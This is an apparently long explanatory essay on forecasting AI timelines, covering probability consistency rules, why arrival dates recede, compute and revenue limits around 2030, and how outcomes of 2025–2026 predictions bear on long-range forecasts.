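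Researchers can check language models for these mistakes on a much larger scale. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked models about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in different future years. Early models sometimes forecast sports records that got better and then worse. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions another failure across dates: models' probabilities that a candidate will lose by April and that the candidate will lose after April often don't add up to 100%. (They should if the candidate is bound to lose eventually.)

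More recent models still make such errors. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 nested questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least one point and whether they would win by at least five. The larger win cannot be more likely, but the model answered each question separately, and neighbouring answers broke this rule by an average of 1.9 percentage points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. If it gave 40% to the one-point win and 50% to the five-point win, the smallest correction would change both to 45%. Such corrections removed every violation but improved the accuracy score by less than 3%. When a second model read the reasoning behind all the answers before revising them, it removed 82% of the violations and improved the score by 9%. A person who gives an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2035 would probably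 also do better to look for the mistake in their reasoning than to average the two figures.

Andrews and Sarkar searched models' forecasts of stock returns for every possible Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit against inconsistent forecasts. In one case a model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges for the next day's return, but 81.7% to the two ranges combined. Across 15 models, the guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked, although the models differed little in accuracy. Adding questions that linked several days made the forecasts less consistent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, found that most models did very well on a similar test of ordering. That test compared different outcomes of a single event, which may be easier to keep in order than separate questions.

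### Today's probability is an average of later ones

The second rule concerns revisions. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 45% chance by 2030 and is waiting for the result of an experiment. There is a 40% chance that the experiment will succeed, and success would raise the forecast to 70%. If failure would change it to x, then:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × x = 45%

x = (45% − 28%) / 0.6 = 28%

The two possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to today's forecast, because today's 45% already accounts for both the experiment succeeding and the experiment failing. Some writers call this conservation of expected evidence, and mathematicians call it the martingale property.

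A forecaster who plans to move to 70% after a success and stay at 45% after a failure breaks the rule. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, those two figures average 55%. The forecaster should either raise the current forecast to 55%, plan a smaller increase after a success, or plan a cut after a failure. Forecasters seem especially likely to forget the cut, since failed experiments often go unannounced.

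The rule applies to each target year separately. Suppose the same forecaster gives 70% by 2040, and success would raise that to 80%. Failure must then lower it to 63%. With a 40% chance of success, the fall after a failure is always two thirds of the rise after a success, so the 2030 forecast could rise by 25 points or fall by 17, and the 2040 forecast could rise by 10 or fall by 7. Evidence that could raise the near forecast a lot and the distant one a little must do the same in reverse if it doesn't turn up. (Stating such plans in advance is a good way to keep to them, and a later section explains how.)

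The averaging rule also limits the chance that a forecast will rise sharply. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 2% chance of arriving by 2028, the chance that this figure will ever reach 20% is at most one in ten. A larger chance would push the average above 2% even if the forecast fell to zero in every other case. In general, the chance that a probability will ever reach x times its current value is at most 1/x. Someone who calls a milestone by 2028 nearly impossible is therefore also predicting with great confidence that nothing in the next two years will make them take it seriously.

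### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next revision, because the rule requires only that the expected change average zero. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you are also 99% sure that your confidence is about to rise. The likely rise is one point and the unlikely fall is 99 points, so the average change is zero. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on testing the reasoning of language models, states the rule too strongly, saying that the direction can never be predicted. This does not affect its score, which measures whether the average change depends on the starting probability.

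Forecasts of arrival dates often change in a predictable direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 45% chance of arriving by 2030, including a 5% chance of arriving next year. If next year passes without the milestone and nothing else happens, the forecast falls to 40/95, or about 42%. The forecaster is therefore 95% sure of a downward revision of about three points. There is a 5% chance that the milestone arrives next year and the forecast rises by 55 points to 100%.

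Carlsmith is mainly concerned with a different kind of predictable revision. Many people, himself included, expect AI to get much better but become more worried each time it does, as if they hadn't expected it. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that AI capable of causing one would exist by then, which implied a risk of about 8% if such AI were built. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed people at science and strategy, he expected to be far more worried than that, so he decided 5% was too low and soon more than doubled it.

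The same check works for timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives 45% by 2030, is 80% sure that next year's models will manage a month of software work unaided, and knows that seeing this would raise the forecast to 55%. By the averaging rule, the forecast would have to fall to 5% if the models failed:

(45% − 0.8 × 55%) / 0.2 = 5%

Few people would react so strongly to one disappointing year. If the forecaster would really say 35% after a failure, then today's forecast should be 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 35% = 51%. The forecaster can make this six-point correction without any new evidence.

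Carlsmith does not think people should always defer to their future feelings. Someone with a fear of flying who knows they will overestimate the risk of a crash once they are on the plane shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. Likewise, a forecaster who knows they get overexcited by product launches shouldn't adjust their forecast in advance. The averaging rule covers what a person would conclude after weighing the evidence properly, and telling this apart from excitement takes judgement. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more by then.

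A good objection to using the rule to criticise other people's past revisions is that a forecaster can follow it and still revise in the same direction for years. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether progress is fast or slow, and it turns out to be slow. The forecaster may move the date later year after year, but couldn't have known beforehand that this would happen, because fast progress would have caused a run of revisions the other way. A run of similar revisions is more suspicious if the forecaster had expected the news that caused them.

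Forecasters also shouldn't keep a bad forecast just to look consistent. Carlsmith's earlier figure of 5% implied less than a 50% chance that he would later move above 10%, as he did, and he thinks the earlier figure was wrong. The rules describe how a person's probabilities should fit together at one time, so they don't require anyone to defend a number they produced carelessly a year ago.

### When AGI is always a few years away

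The date in an AI forecast can recede without any mistake, even when the milestone stays fixed. Receding dates are a common complaint, and critics raised it about Dario Amodei's forecasts. In 2023 he said that AI that seemed like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. Eighteen months later he wrote that AI might resemble a whole country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, which was again about two years off. Others fairly replied that these were different milestones, since holding a conversation is much easier than doing original science.

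The forecaster from the first section gave the milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2028 and had a median in 2034. If 2028 ends without the milestone or other news, the median moves to 2037. The median was about seven and a half years away at the start of 2027 and is nearly nine years away two years later. This revision is consistent with the original forecast, which gave an 80% chance that the milestone would not arrive by 2028. The median moves later because the earliest dates have been ruled out.

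How far the date recedes depends on the spread of the forecast. The three forecasters below all start with a median wait of eight years. The "narrow" forecaster uses a bell curve, with a 50% chance that the wait will be between 6 and 10 years. The "constant" forecaster gives an 8.3% chance of reaching the milestone in each year that it hasn't yet been reached. The "wide" forecaster, from earlier sections, gives a 50% chance of a wait between 4 and 16 years.

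| Forecaster | Median wait at the start | After 8 years without arrival | After 16 years without arrival | Original chance of waiting 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8 years | 2 years | 8 months | 0.3% |
| Constant | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years | 25% |
| Wide | 8 years | 8 years | 10 years | 25% |

The constant forecaster can say "eight years away" forever, and the wide forecaster's wait eventually grows, yet both obey the averaging rule. Their chances for fixed dates change a great deal, even though they seem to learn nothing when critics look only at the median. For instance, after eight years without the milestone, the wide forecaster's chance that it arrives within 16 years of the start has fallen from 75% to 50%.

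The narrow forecaster can't use this defence. If they also say "eight years away" after eight years without arrival, they have made a new forecast. This might be reasonable, but they should admit it and explain what they got wrong. The same goes for someone who gives an 80% chance of arrival within three years, waits three years, and gives 80% again. If the 80% figures were right, the probability of three failures in a row would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. With a 50% chance each time, it would be 12.5%, which could plausibly be bad luck. The complaint about receding dates is therefore strongest against forecasters who were confident, and a date without a probability doesn't show whether they were.

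Overconfidence of this kind seems to be common. Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. For the share of human entrants the best AI would beat in a programming contest by 2027, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them. A few people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions before any of the dates had passed. His respondents were readers who chose to take part, so other groups might do better, but there is no obvious reason to think that people interested enough to fill in a 30-question survey about AI were careless.

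Anyone judging forecasters by their record also has to allow for which outcomes are already visible. An AI milestone that hasn't arrived makes everyone who gave an early date look rash. Scoring "by 2030" forecasts before 2030 creates the opposite distortion. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, points out that such a forecast can come true early but can't fail until its deadline passes. The sample therefore contains only events that happened early, and even a perfect forecaster appears to have given them too low a probability. In Lehmann's simulation of 100,000 events, a forecaster who knew the exact odds looked too cautious at every check before the last deadline had passed.

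He then examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines that were still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.5 percentage points at any given forecast probability. Scoring only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, whatever the outcome, removes this bias. Better still, forecasters could give a probability for each year, so that others can check the early years without waiting for the final deadline.

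### How much a forecast should move

The averaging rule leads to a test of whether a forecaster changes their mind too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines the *movement* of a forecast as the sum of its squared changes, and its *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

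Before two tosses of a fair coin, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that both will be heads. The uncertainty of that forecast, measured as p(1 − p), is 3/16. The forecast rises to 50% if the first toss is heads and drops to 0% if it is tails.

| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
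| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, and no uncertainty remains at the end. In the earlier experiment, the expected movement also equals the average fall in uncertainty, even though the forecast doesn't reach certainty. When the forecast goes from 45% to either 70% or 28%, its expected movement is 0.042, and its uncertainty falls by 0.042 on average.

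The equality follows from the averaging rule in one line. If p is today's forecast and q is the next one, and q averages p, then:

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q)

The test doesn't require known outcomes, so it suits milestones that may be decades away, but it works badly on a single forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.1. Exceeding that would take more than 50 swings of 20 points each. A tighter limit applies to a forecast that keeps bouncing between 20% and 30%. For a rational forecaster, the chance of completing each rise is at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so the chance of ten full bounces is below 0.5%.

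The test works much better on large collections of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts by more than 3,000 people of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others. This is consistent with two well-known errors, overreacting to new information and forgetting what one knew before. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once the researchers had removed very rapid fluctuations.

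AI forecasters have not published enough revisions for this test. Ryan Greenblatt's two revisions for the end of 2028, described in the previous section, add up to a movement of only about 0.03, while the uncertainty rose slightly. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the test on data with a total movement below 3, and reaching 3 would take around 90 forecasters with revisions like Greenblatt's. Even with enough data, the test would miss a forecaster whose forecasts always drift in one direction, which is the complaint about receding dates, because it is designed to detect drift back towards 50%.

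A forecaster can also revise the forecast for one target year too much and for another too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The paper did not compare target years, but one piece of AI news is often strong evidence about one year and weak evidence about another. The company announcement in the previous section should have multiplied the odds by 2.0 for 2028 and 1.3 for 2040. Someone who multiplies both by 1.6 will raise the 2028 forecast from 20% to 29% instead of 33%, and the 2040 forecast from 70% to 79% instead of 75%. If people react to AI news as the paper found they react to other evidence, they will revise their distant forecasts too much after news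 about the near future, and their near forecasts too little.

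## Why 2030 is treated as a turning point

The invented forecaster from the first section expected the yearly odds of reaching the milestone to fall if the next two years passed without it. Many people who forecast AI expect a similar drop, often around 2030. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI will come "this decade or bust", adding that "bust" only means a lower probability per year. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made the same argument at greater length that year, and expected the outcome to become clear between 2028 and 2032.

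The argument is that AI has improved quickly because companies have rapidly increased the computing power behind it. Chip production, electricity supply and investment can't support this growth for much longer. Once computing power grows more slowly, AI will improve more slowly too, and a milestone that is still out of reach by then could take decades.

### How compute has grown so fast

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, or more than a millionfold every ten years. More compute lets a company train a larger model on more data. It also lets researchers run more experiments, which is how they find better algorithms.

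The research group Epoch AI found that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute, and that runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. But runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends the largest will reach that length around 2027.

AI companies have also been taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI used 15% to 20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's total about threefold. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's total kept tripling, their share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's total.

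### What stands in the way

Chip production is hard to speed up. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Manufacturers have met the demand from AI partly by making fewer chips for phones, computers and games. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge share of all chips and memory by 2030, which will leave little more to divert.

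Money is the next limit. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies have taken over most of the existing supply, fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year, even though chips keep improving in value for money. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

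AI companies may find it harder to get enough power than enough money. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's estimate that, on current trends, the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Companies could avoid needing that much power in one place by spreading a training run across several sites.

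Larger projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one or two years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. That would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

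### From slower growth to a lower yearly chance

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much compute a milestone needs, and gives each tenfold increase the same chance of being enough if the earlier ones were not. The chance of reaching the milestone in a given year then depends on how fast compute grows that year. If compute grows fourfold a year, each year provides log₁₀ 4 = 0.60 of a tenfold increase. If growth slows to 50% a year, that drops to log₁₀ 1.5 = 0.18, and the yearly chance falls to somewhat less than a third of what it was.

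*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a similar figure. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, it would take 20 to 25 years to match the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release.

Better algorithms could make up the difference, but Patel expects researchers to have found the easy improvements by then. Todd adds that steady progress has required an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. GPT-4 came about two and a half years after GPT-3. Todd estimates that another advance of that size would take more than 14 years if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling. That is about right if 50% is their combined growth rate, but if each grew by 50%, the advance would take about seven years.

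### What a quiet year does to the forecast

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster gives a milestone a 12% chance of arriving in each year through 2030, and a 3% chance in each year after that, provided it hasn't already arrived:

chance by 2030 = 1 − 0.88⁴ = 40%

chance by 2040 = 1 − 0.88⁴ × 0.97¹⁰ = 56%

Then 2027 passes without the milestone or any other news. The forecast should move back by much more than a year.

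| | Before | Whole forecast moved back a year | Correct revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| Chance by 2035 | 49% | 47% | 41% |
| Chance by 2040 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Chance by 2050 | 67% | 66% | 63% |
| Median year | 2036 | 2037 | 2041 |

The forecast had only four years with a high chance of arrival, and one of them has passed without the milestone. Moving the whole forecast later would give 2031 a high chance too, but nothing has happened to make 2031 more promising. Ruling out the year that passed raises the chance of arrival between 2031 and 2050 from 27% to 31%, and the chance of a later arrival or none from 33% to 37%. If all four years pass without the milestone, the median moves to 2053.

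A one-year shift is sometimes right. If a recession stopped data-centre construction for a year, companies would also reach the limits on money and power a year later, so the good years would be 2028 to 2031. But if companies spend as planned and the new models disappoint, one fewer good year remains. A forecaster who hears that AI is "a year behind" should therefore check whether companies have already used the money and chips.

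### Progress without more compute

Better algorithms, however, might keep AI improving quickly even if compute stops growing quickly. Evidence on this came out in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the *pretraining loss* of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast.

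OpenAI's total compute did not speed up nearly as much, which might suggest that its algorithms have become much better. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of compute within a few months. On this view, the improvement is a one-off, and the slowdown around 2030 is still to come. If the algorithms keep improving at the new rate, the argument for a turning point becomes much weaker. A few more models should help settle this, since a backlog can't last long.

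nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in November 2026, takes a similar view of Anthropic. Its models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, which some people attribute to AI helping with the research. OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, before AI was good enough to help much. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got a single boost from training models to reason, and Anthropic simply got it later.

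That kind of training, called reinforcement learning, comes after pretraining, so the loss figures don't reflect it (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared publicly downloadable models with equal pretraining loss and found that newer ones were still more capable, with ability rising about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If this holds for the leading companies, a complete halt in pretraining gains would halve the pace of progress, a smaller drop than the one in the calculation above. But reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, so this is not evidence that AI can improve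 without compute.

Some algorithms also help more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If many methods are like this, slower growth in compute will also reduce the gains from algorithms. Davidson thinks the effect is real but probably small, given how AI companies are likely to measure their progress.

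### AI that does the research

In Todd's version of the argument, progress need not slow if AI can replace human researchers before the limits arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Patel, expected this to happen. He thought AI able to outperform human programmers would speed up the search for better algorithms, which would lead to AI that could do all of the research. An advance that seems likely to come in 2032 at the normal pace, such as AI that learns on the job, could then come within months.

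Wiblin isn't sure that full automation would make so much difference. An AI company that automated all its staff would still need chips to test ideas. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress, and one researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon. The extra productivity has only kept AI progress roughly steady, presumably because the remaining problems are harder. Wiblin thinks full automation might double the pace of research or multiply it by 20.

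If AI can do most AI research by 2030, the yearly chance of reaching more advanced milestones could rise after that date instead of falling. The compute argument is therefore strongest for forecasts of when AI will be able to do most AI research, because AI can't contribute that much to research until it is close to that point.

### Revenue and the date of the slowdown

In 2025, Todd's pessimistic scenario was that AI would not earn enough to justify training runs costing more than $10 billion, and progress would slow sharply after about 2028. Revenue growth in 2026 has made this much less likely. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year, according to Epoch AI, and to $47 billion by May, according to Wiblin. In July, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for more than $200 billion combined by the end of the year.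 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had expected AI companies' revenue to pass hundreds of billions "before 2030" if it kept tripling every year.

Revenue can pay for more chips only if manufacturers can make them. The rental price of an H100, a 2022 chip, rose about 50% in the first half of 2026, even though the world's AI compute was tripling every year and much better chips were available. Money is therefore a weaker limit than it looked in 2025, and chip supply is probably a stronger one.

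Compute growth has not slowed at the leading companies so far. When Epoch AI wrote about lead times in 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2 times a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth at three times a year for OpenAI and four for Anthropic. The world's supply of AI compute is growing more slowly. The compute in new AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. The leading companies' compute is still growing faster than the supply of chips, as the compute argument assumes, and it can't do so indefinitely.

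News about when the limits will arrive mostly affects the later target years. If the forecaster who assigns a 12% yearly chance learns that this rate will last through 2032, the chance by 2030 stays at 40%, but the chance by 2035 rises from 49% to 58% and the median moves from 2036 to 2032. A forecaster who is unsure when the limits will arrive should lower the yearly chance gradually instead of all at once. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies would still add chips every year even if their spending stopped growing.

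### Multi-decade timelines

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has given a median of 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. Slower growth in compute is one reason to expect such a long wait, especially if AI still needs as much scaling as it has had since ChatGPT. Another is that current training methods may not teach the skills that most jobs require. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and Wiblin says nobody outside the AI companies knows how much it helps with anything else. He describes a café in Stockholm run by an AI, which lost $16,000 of its original $18,000 in two months. (It had also ordered 120 eggs, with no means of cooking them.)

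One café is weak evidence, and most new cafés run by people fail too. Sceptics have also been wrong about what AI needs. Patel had argued that AI could not work as a real employee until it learned on the job, and others had named different missing abilities. Wiblin saw no progress on any of these abilities before AI agents suddenly became useful in late 2025. In 2026 he moved his forecast about a year earlier, but he still sees a real chance that AI research won't be fully automated until the mid-2030s.

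### Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose between Kokotajlo's view and Erdil's, because both men are well informed, as are many of the people who agree with each of them. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must assume they understand the question better than nearly all the experts who disagree. Ord adds that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach.

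Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and a hundred years from now. On this forecast, a book that takes five years to have an effect has about a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so he thinks it keeps about 80% of its expected value. He also thinks plans for 2035 should allow for different governments and different leading AI companies.

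Disagreement among experts is a good reason for a wide forecast, but it doesn't show how to spread the probability across the years. The forecast with a 12% yearly chance until 2030 and 3% afterwards is also very wide, with an 80% chance of arrival between late 2027 and 2089. Ord spreads the probability differently. In 2026 he gave about 20% to the next five years and 50% to arrival by 2038, which implies a yearly chance of about 4% until 2031 and 6% or 7% from then until 2038. His yearly chance rises in the 2030s, when Todd and Patel expect it to fall. If 2030 ends without transformative AI, Ord will have much less reason than they will to move his forecast into the 2040s and beyond.

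## Predictions for 2025 and 2026, and what their outcomes say about later years

Ord expects the yearly chance of transformative AI to rise in the 2030s, while Todd and Patel expect it to fall, and nobody can check yet who is right. But many people published predictions about 2025 and 2026, and a good number have now come true or failed. We can use these outcomes to test how well forecasters understand the current pace of AI. Whether the outcomes should change anyone's forecast for 2030 or 2040 depends on what people with different long-range views had expected for those years.

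### A survey of 421 forecasters

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, an online publication, asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, most of the 421 respondents had been working or studying in AI, usually for five years or less. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

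| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
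| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts look good, though less so when judged by gains instead of final scores. SWE-bench scores rose by 9 points instead of the expected 16, and Cybench scores by 47 instead of 27. Some respondents had assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny.

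The forecasters' main error was underestimating revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, and the true one was probably about $6.4 billion. But even someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, also underestimated revenue. In a review of her answers, she reports that she predicted about $17 billion and overestimated nearly every benchmark.

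Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasts by.

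### When a result bears on a distant year

Suppose one person expects AGI within a few years and another expects it in several decades. A new result should change an onlooker's view of who is right only if the two people had given it different probabilities. The *diagnostic value* of a result for a target year is how far its odds factor for that year is from 1. If both people thought the result equally likely, the factor is 1, however much it surprised them. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks, which voided one of the survey's questions. Hardly anyone expected this, but it has no obvious connection with whether AGI arrives by 2040.

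Suppose the person with short timelines had expected a FrontierMath score of 50% and the person with long timelines 32%, each with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual score of 40.7% is almost exactly halfway between them, so it favours neither. A score of 50% would have favoured short timelines by two to one, and 60% by more than four to one. In the earlier example, where the fast and slow worlds began equally likely, two-to-one evidence for the fast world would raise the chance by 2030 from 45% to 57%, and the chance by 2045 from 74% to 82%.

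The survey's respondents disagreed in roughly this way. People who expected machines to outperform workers before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

If you score people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the difference between two people's scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between their views. Equal scores therefore suggest a Bayes factor near 1, so the 2025 results gave an onlooker little reason to move a forecast for 2030 or 2040 in either direction. Equal scores don't show that the two groups are equally right about 2030. People who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive may still make similar predictions for the next twelve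 months, and then they will score about the same whoever turns out to be right.

Some of the disagreement is over how much benchmark scores show about progress towards AGI. Epoch AI points to Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ on this. Erdil can accept every score in the table and still keep a median of 2045 for the automation of remote work.

Revenue of nearly twice the median forecast should move the long-range forecast of someone like Erdil more than a perfect benchmark score would. In a prediction that jessicata collected in 2025, he gave full automation of remote work about a 30% chance within ten years. He took that possibility seriously because revenue growth would lead to it if it didn't slow down. Higher revenue also pays for more chips, which delays the slowdown in the growth of computing power and so mainly raises the odds for the 2030s.

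Forecasters seem to have underestimated revenue again in 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' annualised revenue in December was $110 billion, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed $300 billion. Wiblin's July estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic alone was already far above her median.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The AI Digest's respondents forecast only one year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers longer-range forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in 2035, while the median expert expected it in 2030.

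AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three language-model benchmarks:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

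The last column is the Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view. The tournament also included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Someone who trusted the two groups equally would have said 5%. After the Olympiad result, they should give the experts 79% of the weight, which raises the forecast to about 7%.

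Multiplying all four ratios gives 65 to one and raises the forecast to 8.9%. That overstates the evidence, because all four outcomes resulted from the same burst of progress in language models. Shifting weight between the two groups can never raise the forecast above the experts' 9%. But even the better group gave only an 8.6% chance to an event that then happened, which is also a reason to doubt both groups. Someone who had considered only these two views should give some weight to a more bullish one, and that could raise the forecast for 2030 much further.

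The experts on climate technology, however, were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and their forecasts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So experts may just be optimistic about their own fields, and the optimists happened to be right about AI. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

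The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. This finding is about risk rather than arrival dates, but in both cases people's long-range views often don't depend on the questions that resolve first.

### What the Olympiad was supposed to show

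AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly and predictably, gave it at most an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, expected more sudden jumps and gave it more than 16%. In February 2022 Christiano wrote down how he would update if AI won gold. He would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is a Bayes factor of two (the ratio of 16% to 8%). He would also raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a very abrupt final stage of progress from 30% to 50%.

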